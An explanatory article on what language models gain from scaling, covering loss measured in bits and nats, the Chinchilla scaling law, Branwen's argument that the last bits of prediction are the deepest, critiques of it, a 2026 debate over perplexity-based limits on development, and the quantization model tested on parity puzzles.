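# What language models learn at larger scale: rarer, harder or more valuable skills

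## What changes in a language model as it is scaled up

A large language model is a neural network, a program whose behavior depends on billions of adjustable numbers. Its basic task is to predict text. Given the start of a passage, it assigns a probability to every token that might come next. A token is a word or part of a word, on average four to five characters of English. In pretraining, the first and broadest stage of training, a developer has the model predict trillions of tokens from web pages, books and computer code. After each batch of predictions, the training procedure adjusts the numbers slightly to raise the probabilities of the tokens that actually came next. The model can learn to spell, translate and solve equations this way, because each skill helps it predict some of the text.

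Scaling up a language model means training a larger network on more text, which takes more computation. *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* (Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, 2025) attributes much of the progress from OpenAI's GPT-1 (2018) to GPT-4 (2023) to a millionfold increase in pretraining. Each increase in scale improves prediction by a small amount that researchers can forecast, but they find it much harder to forecast what the improved model will be able to do. They also disagree about what the late, small gains consist of. These might be bits of knowledge that hardly anyone needs, or the most demanding reasoning that text contains.

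### Loss, in bits and nats

Researchers measure how well a language model predicts text by its loss, which is the average surprisal of the token that actually comes next. A token's surprisal is −log p, where p is the probability the model gave it. Surprisal is measured in bits if the logarithm is base 2 and in nats if it is natural, and one nat is about 1.44 bits.

Suppose a passage begins "The capital of France is" and the next word is "Paris". A small model gives "Paris" a probability of 1/2, so its loss on that token is −log₂(1/2) = 1 bit, or 0.69 nats. A larger model gives it 3/4, and the loss falls to −log₂(3/4) = 0.42 bits, or 0.29 nats. A probability of 1 would give a loss of zero, while a probability of 1/1000 would give a loss of about 10 bits.

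The loss is an older measure than today's models. *Large language models and the entropy of English* (Scheibner, Smith and Bialek, 2025) traces it to the "guessing game" in which Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory, had people predict written English character by character. Training a language model is essentially the same game. The loss can also be read as a code length, the average number of bits per token that a computer would need to store the text if it used the model's predictions to compress it.

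No predictor can bring the average loss on real text to zero, because writers are partly unpredictable. Suppose that three quarters of writers continue the sentence about France with "Paris" and one quarter with "beautiful". A perfect predictor would assign exactly those probabilities and still average 0.81 bits of loss. A model that gives each word a probability of 1/2 averages 1 bit. The 0.81 bits are the irreducible loss, and the remaining 0.19 bits are the reducible loss, which a better model could remove. *Scaling Laws for Autoregressive Generative Modeling* (Henighan, Kaplan and colleagues, 2020) used these names for the two parts of the loss curves it fitted to models of images, video and mathematics. The split holds exactly for any predictor, because the loss equals the entropy of the text (its inherent unpredictability) plus a measure of how far the model's probabilities are from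 the true ones (Ravanbakhsh, Nitchi and Ngo, 2026, *Scaling Laws of Ensemble Uncertainty in Language Models*).

### The scaling law

Three quantities describe the size of a pretraining run. N is the number of parameters, the adjustable numbers in the network. D is the number of training tokens. Compute, C, is the number of arithmetic operations, and a common approximation puts it at 6 × N × D. Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, trained over 400 models, from 70 million to more than 16 billion parameters, and summarized their losses in one formula:

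L = E + A/N^a + B/D^b

E is the irreducible loss. The term A/N^a is the penalty for a network of limited size, since even a perfectly trained model with N parameters falls short of the ideal predictor. The term B/D^b is the penalty for training on a limited sample of text and for a limited number of steps. The constants A, B, a and b come from fitting the curve to the measured losses. The formula is a power law with a constant added, so every tenfold increase in N shrinks the second term by the same factor.

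The constants in the original paper were somewhat off. In *Chinchilla Scaling*, Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024) rebuilt 240 of the data points from a published chart and found that the fitting procedure had stopped too early and that rounding had added to the error. Their fit gives E = 1.817, A = 482, a = 0.348, B = 2,085 and b = 0.366, with the loss in nats per token.

With these values, even a tenfold increase in compute lowers the total loss only slightly. Chinchilla, the model that Hoffmann and colleagues built to test their law, had 70 billion parameters and 1.4 trillion training tokens. The formula puts its loss at 1.817 + 0.082 + 0.075 = 1.974 nats. With ten times the compute, divided equally between a larger network and more text as Hoffmann and colleagues recommend, the loss becomes 1.817 + 0.055 + 0.049 = 1.921 nats. The total falls by less than 3 percent, but the reducible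 part (the last two terms) falls by about a third. Another tenfold increase would lower the loss by a further 0.035 nats.

Chinchilla's ratio of 20 training tokens per parameter became a rule of thumb. The survey *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) repeats it and stresses that the ratio is optimal only for reaching the lowest loss on a fixed training budget. A developer who expects many users has reason to train a smaller model for longer, because a smaller model costs less to run.

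Better methods can reduce the compute needed to train a model, so comparisons across years often use effective compute, which counts an efficiency gain as additional compute. The gain is measured by how much compute the old method would have needed to reach the same loss as the new one. *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024) applied this measure to the switch from an earlier rule for dividing compute between parameters and text to the rule of Hoffmann and colleagues. The switch alone was equivalent to using 1.75 times the compute for models the size of GPT-2 and four times the compute for those the size of Google's PaLM.

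How much reducible loss the best models have left depends on the floor E, which nobody can observe directly. Henighan and colleagues could not obtain a meaningful estimate for language in 2020, and they noted that a fitted floor equals the true entropy of the data only if an infinitely large network with unlimited data could match that data exactly. The floor also depends on how much context the predictor has. Scheibner and colleagues found that the loss on web text keeps falling as a model sees more of the preceding passage, out to about 10,000 characters, with no sign of leveling off. Ravanbakhsh and colleagues estimate a floor of 0.317 nats per byte (roughly, per character) for web text from August 2026, with a range from 0.260 to 0.334. In a separate test with at most 512 bytes of context, they extrapolated a floor of 0.593 bits per byte from the losses of existing models. The best open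 model they scored, Moonshot AI's Kimi-K2-Base, reached 0.638. If the extrapolation is right, only about 7 percent of that model's loss was still reducible.

### Why the loss cannot identify abilities

The loss is an average over all tokens, so very different changes can lower it by the same amount. If a skill matters for one token in 10,000, and learning it raises the probability a model gives the right token from 1 percent to 99 percent, the loss on those tokens falls by 6.6 bits, but the average falls by only 0.0007 bits. A tiny improvement spread evenly over every token would lower the average just as much. A tenfold increase from Chinchilla's size lowers the loss by 0.053 nats, or 0.076 bits. That reduction could come from learning more than a hundred such skills, or from small improvements on every token without learning any of them.

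The overall loss curve also averages together predictions that improve at different speeds. Scheibner and colleagues tracked a 1.7-billion-parameter model during training and found that its predictions from short contexts soon came close to their final quality, while its predictions from long contexts improved much more slowly.

Small gains in prediction can have large effects. The newsletter Interconnects' *How scaling changes model behavior* gives the example of a task with 1,000 steps that must all succeed. At 99.9 percent reliability per step, the whole task succeeds 36.8 percent of the time; at 99.99 percent, it succeeds about 90 percent of the time. If each step were one token, and the model's probability for the right token rose from 99.9 to 99.99 percent, the loss on those tokens would fall by only 0.0013 bits per token. The calculation assumes that errors are independent. If they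 instead cluster at a few steps that require something the model has never learned, a general gain in reliability helps much less.

Henighan and colleagues observed a related effect in image models. As the models grew, their loss at predicting images leveled off near the lowest achievable value, but after further training on labeled images, larger models still classified images more accurately than smaller ones. The researchers concluded that the last few bits may hold important information about content. The result does not show what the last few bits hold for text.

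### Rare, hard and valuable

Rarity, difficulty and value are easy to confuse when describing the skills that language models learn only at larger scale. A skill is rare if it helps to predict only a small share of the tokens in the training text. It is hard if a model must combine many steps to get the answer, however often the problem comes up. It is valuable if people would pay for the result.

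The year a village church acquired its bell is rare knowledge that may appear on only two web pages. Recalling it takes no reasoning, because a model either has the date stored or does not, and few people would pay to know it.

Long arithmetic is the opposite case, a skill that is common but hard. Sums appear throughout the training text, in accounts, homework and tables of results, but any particular sum of two long numbers is probably new. A model cannot practically store all the answers, so it has to work through the digits, carrying from one column to the next, and each additional column adds a step. The skill is worth little by itself because a calculator can do the same sums at almost no cost.

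A specialist's diagnosis of an unusual disease is rare in text and well paid, but it is not always hard in the sense used here. Some diagnoses require a doctor to weigh a dozen findings against one another, while others follow at once from a single telltale sign that few doctors have read about. In the second case, the patient pays for a rare fact. The price of an answer depends on how many people can supply it and on what is at stake, and the number of reasoning steps determines neither.

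A high loss doesn't prove that text is difficult. A model has a high loss on a random telephone number, which no amount of reasoning could predict, whereas the last line of an intricate proof may be almost certain to anyone who has followed the argument.

### Two positions, and a second route to new abilities

*The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling* (Michaud, Liu and colleagues, 2023) proposes that knowledge and skills come in indivisible pieces, called quanta, and that models learn the ones used most often in the text first. If so, each increase in scale adds quanta that are needed for fewer and fewer tokens. The blog post *Whence the Fractals in our Stars* (2026) similarly attributes scaling laws to increasingly rare features in natural data.

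In the 2020 essay *The Scaling Hypothesis*, Gwern Branwen argues that once a model has learned the easy patterns in text, only reasoning and an understanding of the world could remove its remaining errors. On this view, the last bits of improvement are the deepest and most valuable.

Both positions can be partly right, since passages that demand deep reasoning may also be scarce. They still lead to different expectations about problems that are common but deep, or rare but shallow. Branwen's position also links depth to value, and the arithmetic example shows that evidence for one is not by itself evidence for the other.

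"Scale" in this debate mainly means the scale of pretraining. Developers now also add abilities through reinforcement learning, a later stage in which a model attempts tasks, such as math or programming problems, and is rewarded when it succeeds. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative estimates that reinforcement learning yields between 1,000 and 1,000,000 times less information per hour of training than pretraining. In pretraining the model is corrected on every token, while a long attempt at a task may produce only a single right-or-wrong result, which carries at most one bit of information.

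Reinforcement learning lets developers choose which skills a model practices. A model can practice a skill many thousands of times even if ordinary text rarely calls for it, so how often the skill appears on the web no longer determines when the model learns it. Hoffmann and colleagues' formula does not cover this stage of training. When a company releases a model that has had both more pretraining and more reinforcement learning than its predecessor, a new ability could have come from either, so the clearest evidence about scale comes from models that differ only in their pretraining.

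## The argument that the last bits of prediction are the deepest

Gwern Branwen wrote *The Scaling Hypothesis* in 2020, shortly after OpenAI announced GPT-3. GPT-3 was 117 times larger than its predecessor, GPT-2, and could learn a new task from a few examples in its prompt, although OpenAI had trained it only to predict text. To explain why a better predictor should become more capable, Branwen follows a single model through training and describes what it still gets wrong at each level of loss.

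### From letter frequencies to causal reasoning

Branwen measures loss in bits per character. An untrained model spreads its probability evenly over the 256 possible values of a byte, so its loss is 8 bits. Learning that "e" is more common than "z", and that a space appears about every five characters, lowers the loss to about 5 bits. This happens very quickly because every character of the training text carries some evidence about letter frequencies. The model next learns words, spelling and punctuation, which lowers the loss to 3 to 4 bits. This takes longer because there are many thousands of words and each appears only occasionally. At this stage, the model's output is spelled correctly but makes no sense.

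At a loss a little below 3 bits, the model has learned which words tend to appear together, such as that Washington may appear near Jefferson. At about 2 bits, it has also learned something about word order, so that "Jefferson was President after" points to an earlier president, and the sentences it writes begin to make sense. Each further reduction of 0.1 bits is now harder and takes longer. Somewhere between 1 and 2 bits, the model's output sounds human for a few sentences. The remaining errors are mostly inconsistencies over longer stretches: a character is alive in one sentence and dead ten sentences later, an argument drifts off topic, or someone does something physically improbable.

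These errors add very little to the average loss. Branwen's example is the sentence "Janelle ate some ice cream, because she likes sweet things like ice cream". A model that cannot connect the name with the pronoun has to guess between "he" and "she", so it gives the right word a probability of 1/2 and loses 1 bit. The sentence has 73 characters, so the loss is about 0.014 bits per character, which fits Branwen's figure of just under 0.02. The average loss over a whole corpus is smaller, because most sentences contain no such choice. If one came up every 1,000 characters, perfect handling of pronouns would reduce the loss by 0.001 bits per character. Branwen puts the remaining long-range errors below even the ten-thousandths of a bit.

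The example shows that a mistake any reader would notice can barely raise the loss. It is weaker evidence that the last bits of prediction are the deepest, because pronouns are among the most common words in English and linking "Janelle" to "she" takes a single association.

The last step of the argument compares models with people. Branwen puts human performance near 0.7 bits per character and the gap between models and people at more than 0.4 bits. The essay also cites Claude Shannon's 1951 estimate of 0.6 to 1.3 bits, which came from the guessing game. According to Branwen, the gap contains everything that models still miss, such as the fact that ice cream in a freezer stays frozen, or what a dozen scheming dinner guests believe about one another. Branwen considers the last bits the deepest and most valuable because a model that has exhausted the statistical shortcuts can lower its loss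 further only by getting such passages right.

### GPT-2, GPT-3 and people in the same units

Branwen's evidence that scaling delivers such gains in practice is the step from GPT-2 to GPT-3. He gives GPT-2 a loss of about 3.3 and GPT-3 a loss of about 1.73, and concludes that GPT-3 roughly halved the loss. But the two figures appear to be in different units, the first in bits and the second in nats. Branwen calculates the first by taking the base-2 logarithm of GPT-2's perplexity of 10, which gives 3.32 bits. A perplexity of 10 means that the model is on average as uncertain as if it were choosing among 10 equally likely tokens. The second figure comes from a fitted scaling law, 2.57 × C^−0.048, where C is GPT-3's training compute of 3,640 petaflop/s-days. Researchers usually fit such laws in nats, and this one appears to be in nats too.

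| Model | Branwen's figure | Nats per token | Bits per token | Bits per character, at 4 to 5 characters per token |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 3.32 | 2.30 | 3.32 | 0.66–0.83 |
| GPT-3 | 1.73 | 1.73 | 2.50 | 0.50–0.63 |
| Hypothetical successor with 1,000 times the compute | 1.24 | 1.24 | 1.80 | 0.36–0.45 |

Branwen asked what a further 30 percent reduction in loss would bring if the first 50 percent had brought so much. In consistent units, the loss fell by 25 percent from GPT-2 to GPT-3, and the formula predicts a slightly larger fall of 28 percent for the next step. This correction makes Branwen's question more pressing. However, the formula has no term for irreducible loss and would eventually predict a loss of zero, so 28 percent is probably an overestimate.

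The last column is a bigger problem for the argument. GPT-3 was already below 0.7 bits per character in 2020, and GPT-2 was close, although Branwen thought that even the hypothetical successor would fall short of human level. The conversion is rough, and texts differ in how predictable they are, but Kimi-K2-Base also scored below 0.7 in the test by Ravanbakhsh and colleagues.

A direct comparison supports the same conclusion. In *Language Models Are Better Than Humans at Next-token Prediction*, Shlegeris, Roger and colleagues (2022) had 60 people guess each next token in random web passages before seeing it. Over 18,530 guesses, people were right 29 percent of the time, while GPT-3 was right 56 percent of the time. Even GPT-Neo-125M, with about a thousandth of GPT-3's parameters, beat every participant. Practice did not help much. The seven people who made more than 500 guesses, which took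 about five hours, scored between 26 and 32 percent.

Models assign a probability to every possible token rather than just guessing the most likely one. Nobody can write down 50,000 probabilities, so Shlegeris and colleagues estimated human perplexity indirectly. They showed 54 people a passage with two candidate tokens, one real and one generated by a small version of GPT-2, and asked how likely each was to be the real one. People did worse than small GPT-2 models on this measure too. This second experiment is less reliable than the first because participants could choose only among 11 percentages, some found the scoring hard to follow, and overconfident people score badly however well they know English. Some of the gap in the first experiment also arises because models divide text into odd fragments. When the researchers counted only whole-word tokens, the gap narrowed considerably, though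 the filter also removed many rare names.

GPT-2 was nevertheless much worse than people at writing coherent text. Predicting text requires weighing all the plausible continuations, which is easier with knowledge of how common each surname or stock phrase is, whereas writing requires only one reasonable continuation. *The pitfalls of next-token prediction* (2024) adds that models may have predicted better than people simply because they store more general knowledge, and that a good next-token predictor may still plan badly.

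So a model can beat the human average without having the abilities that Branwen expected at that level. Branwen's own wording sets a stricter condition, that the model predict as well as a person on every string of text. A model can do much better than people on surnames and boilerplate, do worse on the last line of a proof, and still have a lower average loss. The 0.7-bit line therefore does not mark the point where reasoning begins. Researchers can measure loss word by word to find out whether the loss remaining below that line falls on words that require reasoning to predict.

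### Perfect prediction and reasoning

Without the human benchmark, the argument depends on three claims, each of which could be true without the others: perfect prediction requires reasoning, models learn reasoning last, and small late gains in prediction are the most valuable.

Even critics accept that perfect prediction requires reasoning. In *larger language models may disappoint you*, the blogger nostalgebraist, writing as nost (2021), gives the example of a textbook on étale cohomology, a branch of abstract mathematics. A model that could not write such a book would not predict it as well as possible, so its loss could still fall. The same is true of a model that could not produce the arguments that each economist at a roundtable would invent on the spot.

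But a perfect predictor would also have to know what year each village church got its bell. The claim covers the whole gap between today's models and the floor, and we can't tell from it how much of that gap is reasoning and how much is trivia. Predicting text well is also different from being right. As nost points out, people wrote the training text, with all their errors, and a good predictor has to work out which mistakes a given writer is about to make and reproduce them.

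Branwen also doubted this part of the argument, writing that it "feels too much like a magic trick". Computer science has other procedures that would solve every problem in theory but would need a computer larger than the universe. Learning to reason from text might take more text than exists. The models might be too small by many orders of magnitude, or their design might keep them from improving beyond a mediocre level. Or a model might go on absorbing "more and more literal data and facts" without ever learning to reason, which is close to what the opposing view of scaling predicts. Branwen set these doubts aside on the basis of a single case, the success of GPT-3.

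### The order in which abilities appear

*The Scaling Hypothesis* offers a mechanism for the claim that reasoning comes late. A network learns memorized answers and superficial patterns first because they are the easiest to represent. It could probably store tens of thousands of individual sums in the space that a general method for addition would take up. Early in training, storing sums is the more efficient use of that space. But text from the whole internet contains far too many different sums to store, and at some point the general method becomes the more efficient way to predict them. The model may then switch to it fairly suddenly.

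This mechanism needs problems that come up often, in many variations. Branwen acknowledges this in an analogy with human action. People perform everyday actions well because they get so much practice. A rare problem may come up so seldom that remembering its solution is the best anyone can do. Flexible reasoning is useful for the problems in between, which resemble one another without being the same. If that is right, the last bits might not be deep at all. After a model has learned the general methods, the rarest material would remain, which it can only memorize.

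Du, Zeng and colleagues (2024) provided some of the first systematic evidence on the order in which language models learn skills in *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective*. They trained models with 1.5, 6 and 32 billion parameters on up to 3 trillion tokens of English and Chinese, saved a copy of each about every 43 billion tokens, and evaluated the copies on 12 tests. They also trained 28 smaller models from scratch. Models with the same loss got about the same scores, regardless of their size or how much text they were trained on.

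On eight of the tests, scores rose steadily from the start as the loss fell. These covered trivia, everyday common sense, reading comprehension and working out what a pronoun refers to. On the other four, every model did no better than chance until its loss fell to about 2.2 nats per token, and then scores began to climb. These four were two sets of multiple-choice exam questions (MMLU in English and C-Eval in Chinese), a set of math word problems called GSM8K, and its Chinese translation.

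Scoring can make improvement look sudden, because a multiple-choice answer is marked right or wrong, which hides any progress short of the right answer. Du and colleagues therefore repeated the analysis for the exam questions with two continuous measures. The probability that models gave to the correct option stayed flat until the same threshold. The Brier score, which measures the squared error of the probabilities, improved earlier, but before the threshold it got no better than 0.75, the score of a model that gives each of four options 25 percent. The question format does not explain the delay either, because the reading comprehension test used a similar format and had no threshold.

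Du and colleagues suspect that the late tests are simply harder, which would support Branwen. Word problems take several steps, but the exam questions also draw on a wider range of knowledge, including law and medicine, so they are rarer as well as harder. To separate rarity from difficulty, researchers need artificial tasks in which they can set frequency and depth independently. The 1.5-billion-parameter model also passed the threshold, and scores kept rising as the loss fell further, so even these late abilities did not require the last bits of prediction.

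The value of 2.2 applies only to this experiment, because the loss depends on the training text and on how a model divides text into tokens. Du and colleagues also do not claim that larger models will cross further thresholds. The survey *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025) describes later attempts to explain such thresholds. One attributes new abilities to competition inside the network between circuits that memorize and circuits that generalize, an explanation similar to Branwen's account of addition.

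### What a small gain is worth

Branwen again uses human decisions to support the claim about value. Almost everything people do in a day goes equally well for everyone, but a single bad choice out of millions can land someone in prison. A small improvement in average decision quality may therefore matter a great deal if it affects the decisions with serious consequences. The analogy shows that a small gain can be valuable, but it gives no reason to think that the next tenfold increase in compute will improve predictions where they matter most, since the loss weights a token in a contract and a token in an advertisement equally.

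nost accepts that the loss will keep falling, that it may fall all the way to the floor, and that a model at the floor would have a large share of human abilities. The disagreement is about speed. Most of the abilities people care about could be "locked away in the very last tiny sliver of loss", a difference so small that researchers would need far larger test sets to detect it. If a noticeably smarter model takes one more order of magnitude of compute, the argument matters a great deal. If it takes a hundred, the argument is true and of no practical use.

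In the corrected scaling law fit to the data of Hoffmann and colleagues, each tenfold increase in compute removes about a third of the remaining reducible loss. Removing 90 percent of what Chinchilla had left would take between five and six such increases, and removing 99 percent would take about eleven, though better algorithms would reduce the compute needed. Abilities that depend on removing the first third are one tenfold increase away, while those that depend on removing the last hundredth are out of reach for any foreseeable budget. The scaling law does not show which part of the loss a given ability depends on.

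In 2021, nost also doubted that GPT-3 was much smarter than its predecessors. On most of OpenAI's tests, GPT-3 with a handful of examples did about as well as BERT-Large, a model 500 times smaller that researchers had trained further on each task. To nost, scale seemed mainly to make existing abilities more reliable and easier to reach. Part of the apparent progress could come from larger models guessing better what the prompt's writer wanted. These are fair criticisms of how people measured progress at the time, though nost added when publishing the post that some of its claims no longer seemed right.

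Language models now solve open problems in mathematics, contrary to the accompanying forecast that future models would not be smart in any way that GPT-2 was not. Evidently, not all of the missing abilities lay in a last sliver of prediction that models could not reach. It is less clear how much lower loss contributed, because developers had also added reinforcement learning by then.

### Perplexity as a yardstick in 2026

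That question became practical in November 2026, when OpenAI's chief scientist proposed using the loss to decide how far AI development should go. Pachocki (2026) argues in *Perplexity and Intelligence* that the many techniques of modern AI mostly harness an intelligence that comes from one simple process, training a better predictor, which is close to Branwen's view. He suggested that developers adopt common limits based partly on perplexity, and not cross a limit until their ability to understand and monitor AI behavior has reached a set milestone. On November 30, OpenAI's Sam Altman and Greg Brockman followed with their own essay on pacing development.

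With the proposal, OpenAI published the losses of 13 models, measured on code from its own codebase that it had kept out of training. *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing* (Raschka, 2026) explains that the published measure, log-perplexity, uses the natural logarithm, so it is the usual loss in nats per token. According to The Rupture Brief's *OpenAI's Chief Scientist Wants Rival Labs to Agree on a Stopping Point* (2026), GPT-3.5 had a loss of about 0.99, and models began to resolve open mathematical problems at about 0.76. The difference is about a third of a bit per token. It lowers perplexity from about 2.7 to 2.1, which is equivalent to choosing among 2.1 equally likely tokens instead of 2.7.

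At first sight, this is what Branwen expected, since a small gain in prediction came with very valuable abilities. The timing also fits. In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) calculate that the loss fell by about 0.022 nats a year from 2022 to early 2026 and by about 0.156 nats a year after that, about seven times as fast.

The earlier years fit much less well. Don't Worry About the Vase's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026) points out that the loss hardly changed in the almost three years between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, and attributes nearly all of OpenAI's progress in that time to later stages of training. It also quotes the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky's remark that nobody had predicted which abilities would appear at which loss. Branwen had admitted the same about GPT-3 six years earlier. The philosopher Toby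 Ord suspects that the shape of OpenAI's curve is partly an artifact of how the company measured it.

Anthropic replied on December 4 in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026), which included the company's own loss curve. Jared Kaplan, a co-founder of Anthropic, calls the loss an excellent research tool that can forecast how strong a model will be after pretraining. But he considers it a poor basis for a limit, mainly because it does not capture reinforcement learning. Part of the evidence, reproduced in oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026), is a comparison of OpenAI's losses with scores on Anthropic's internal index of capabilities.

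| Model | Pretraining loss (nats per token) | Capability index |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | about 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | about 0.876 | 137 |

OpenAI's o1 and o3 are reasoning models, which had much more reinforcement learning than GPT-4o. Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, attributes much of the 22-point gap in scores between GPT-4o and o3 to this additional training. GPT-4.5 was mainly a larger pretraining run. It predicted text better than o3 but scored 12 points lower. Three of Anthropic's models, Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet, had almost the same loss but scored 130, 133 and 140.

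The same table contains some evidence for Branwen's argument. From GPT-4o to GPT-4.5, the loss fell by only 0.028 nats, while the index rose by 10 points. If pretraining accounts for most of that rise, a very small improvement in prediction raised the score considerably, though this kind of index cannot distinguish better reasoning from more knowledge.

Kaplan also objects that developers could shift their measured loss by changing the mix of training data or the format of the test. Kaplan adds that a limit based on loss would push them toward more reinforcement learning, which may be the more dangerous path. No one can compare the two companies' losses directly, because each measures on its own code.

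A few days earlier, Vladimir Ivanov had estimated how much models improve without a lower loss in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve*. He took 19 reasoning models with published weights, released between January 2025 and July 2026, and measured how well each one's base model predicted text newer than its training data. Among models with the same perplexity, scores on a public capabilities index rose by 6.9 points a year. The best open models as a group improved by 13.3 points a year, so about half of the pace would remain even if perplexity stopped improving. The result was nearly the same for code and ordinary web text, which eases the worry that OpenAI's figures apply only to programming. Ivanov is unsure whether the result holds for the leading closed models.

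## The quantization model and its test on parity puzzles

Branwen's essay gives a reason to expect late improvements in prediction to be deep, but it doesn't explain why the loss should follow a smooth power law. Michaud and colleagues explain the curve without appealing to depth. In their theory, the loss falls more and more slowly because the quanta, or pieces of knowledge and skill, that a model still lacks are increasingly rare.

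### Three hypotheses

The name recalls Max Planck's assumption in 1900 that energy comes in discrete packets. A quantum of knowledge or skill is an indivisible module inside a network. It might retrieve a fact, carry out an algorithm or supply some other basic skill, such as continuing a numbered list. Michaud and colleagues make three assumptions about quanta:

- Many prediction problems break down into a list of quanta. A network either has a quantum or lacks it, and its performance depends only on which ones it has.
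- Some quanta reduce the loss more than others, which gives them a natural order, the "Q Sequence". A well-trained network learns them in that order, so scaling up simply takes it further down the list.
- The frequencies at which the quanta help with prediction follow a power law, much as word frequencies do in Zipf's law, where a word's frequency is roughly proportional to one over its rank.

How much a quantum reduces the average loss depends on how often it helps and how much it helps each time. In the main version of the theory, Michaud and colleagues assume that all quanta help by the same amount each time, so only frequency determines their order.

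### From use frequencies to a power law

Number the quanta k = 1, 2, 3 and so on, from the most to the least often needed. The probability that quantum k helps to predict a randomly chosen token is

p_k = k^−(α+1) / ζ(α+1)

Here α is a positive constant, and dividing by ζ(α+1), the sum of k^−(α+1) over all k, makes the probabilities add up to 1. Each token depends on a single quantum, and learning that quantum lowers the loss on the token by a fixed amount g.

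A network with the first n quanta still loses an avoidable g on every token that depends on a later one. Its reducible loss is therefore g times the sum of p_k over all k greater than n. Replacing the sum with an integral gives

reducible loss ≈ g × n^−α / (α × ζ(α+1))

This is a power law in n, the number of quanta learned. Nobody can count quanta directly, so Michaud and colleagues relate n to quantities developers control.

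Suppose first that network size is the bottleneck. If every quantum takes up the same number of parameters, a network with ten times the parameters has room for ten times the quanta. The reducible loss is then proportional to N^−α, so the parameter exponent is α.

If the amount of text limits learning, the network learns a quantum only after seeing a threshold number of examples of it, τ. In a training set of D tokens, quantum k comes up about D × p_k times, so the last quantum the network learns, n, satisfies D × p_n = τ. Since p_n is proportional to n^−(α+1), n is proportional to D^(1/(α+1)). Substituting this into the formula for the loss gives a data exponent of α/(α+1). This is smaller than the parameter exponent because each new quantum is rarer than the last and takes more text to learn. The same exponent applies to the number of training steps if the time needed to learn a quantum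 is inversely proportional to its frequency.

The theory therefore predicts one exponent from the other. Michaud and colleagues checked this prediction against exponents from earlier scaling studies and judged the data too messy to support or contradict it. The corrected fit to Hoffmann and colleagues' data matches the prediction poorly. Its parameter exponent is 0.348, which implies a data exponent of 0.258, but the fitted data exponent is 0.366.

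The power law does not depend much on the assumption that all quanta help equally. Michaud and colleagues also considered a network that predicts tokens from their overall frequency when it lacks the relevant quantum. Its loss is higher on rare tokens, so learning a rare quantum reduces its loss more. The reducible loss still closely follows a power law, apart from a slowly changing logarithmic factor.

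### How rare the next skills are

On Pythia, a family of open language models, Michaud and colleagues measured a parameter exponent of 0.083. The formulas above let us calculate what this implies for successive sets of skills, which their paper does not do. The table shows the results as a network grows from 1,000 quanta to 10,000 and then to 100,000.

| Calculated with α = 0.083 | First 1,000 quanta | Next 9,000 | Next 90,000 |
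|---|---|---|---|
| Share of all tokens they help to predict | 46% | 9.4% | 7.7% |
| Frequency of the rarest quantum among them | 1 token in 22,000 | 1 in 270,000 | 1 in 3.3 million |

Each tenfold increase in the number of quanta a network learns cuts the reducible loss by about 17 percent. The last quantum learned becomes about 12 times rarer, but the new batch of quanta as a whole comes up about 83 percent as often as the previous batch because it contains ten times as many. The new batch is therefore nearly as useful for predicting text as the one before it, even though a given skill in it may be of no use to almost everyone.

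Learning ten times as many quanta takes far more than ten times the compute, because the network and the training text both have to grow. If compute is proportional to parameters times data, and neither limits learning more than the other, learning n quanta takes compute proportional to n^(2+α). A tenfold increase in compute then yields about 3.0 times as many quanta, and the last one learned is about 3.3 times rarer than before. The reducible loss falls by about 9 percent.

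That is much less than the third that the corrected scaling law implies for each tenfold increase in compute. The Pythia exponent describes the fall in total loss, while the corrected fit first subtracts an irreducible part, and the remainder shrinks proportionally faster. With an exponent of 0.348, tenfold compute yields about 2.7 times as many quanta, the reducible loss falls by 29 percent, and the marginal quantum becomes 3.8 times rarer. The choice of exponent makes little difference to that last figure but matters much more for the tranches. After a tenfold increase in the number of quanta, the new tranche would come up only 45 percent as often as the one before it, instead of 83 percent.

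In principle, researchers could also use the theory to forecast particular abilities. Michaud and colleagues suggest estimating how often a skill would help to predict the training text. This would give the skill's place in the sequence, and so the scale at which it should appear. The method works only if frequency determines the order in which models learn skills.

### The parity experiment

Nobody has a list of the quanta of English, so Michaud and colleagues built an artificial dataset whose quanta they knew. It consists of puzzles about parity, which is whether a group of bits contains an even or odd number of ones.

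Each puzzle is a string of 600 bits. The first 500 are control bits, one for each of 500 subtasks, and exactly one is set to 1 to indicate which subtask applies. The other 100 are task bits with random values. Each subtask has its own fixed subset of three task bits, and the correct answer is the parity of those three. For example, if subtask 2 uses bits 7, 31 and 90, and their values are 1, 0 and 1, the number of ones is even and the answer is 0. Training provides only the strings and correct answers, so the network must learn which bits matter for each subtask.

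Parity suits a theory of indivisible skills because partial knowledge doesn't help. Someone who knows two of the three relevant bits can only guess the answer, since the third is equally likely to make the total even or odd. There are 161,700 ways to choose three bits out of 100, and solving one subtask gives no information about which bits another uses.

The researchers made subtask i appear with a probability proportional to i^−1.4, which corresponds to α = 0.4. By this formula, the most common subtask accounts for about a third of all examples and the rarest for about one in 17,000. They trained simple networks with a single hidden layer and varied three quantities:

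- the width of the hidden layer, from 10 to 500 neurons, with a constant supply of new examples;
- the number of training steps, up to 200,000;
- the number of different training examples, from 10,000 to 5 million, with a network wide enough that its size was not a bottleneck.

In all three cases, the average loss fell roughly as a power law. The loss on each individual subtask stayed on a plateau for a while and then dropped quickly. These drops came at different times, so the smooth average was made up of hundreds of sudden improvements. With more data or more neurons, the networks solved more subtasks, roughly in order of frequency. The order was less regular when the researchers varied the number of neurons, possibly because a network's random starting values influence which subtasks it learns.

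*Neural Dynamics as the Composition of Quantized Units* (2026) measures this smoothing in a similar set of parity tasks. The average loss fell 22.6 times more gradually than the loss on a typical single task.

The same mechanism could explain why only some tests of language models show thresholds. An ability improves gradually with scale if it depends on several quanta far apart in the sequence, and appears suddenly if it depends on one quantum or on several close together. The four tests on which Du and colleagues found a threshold would then draw on skills of similar frequency, while trivia questions would draw on facts spread throughout the sequence.

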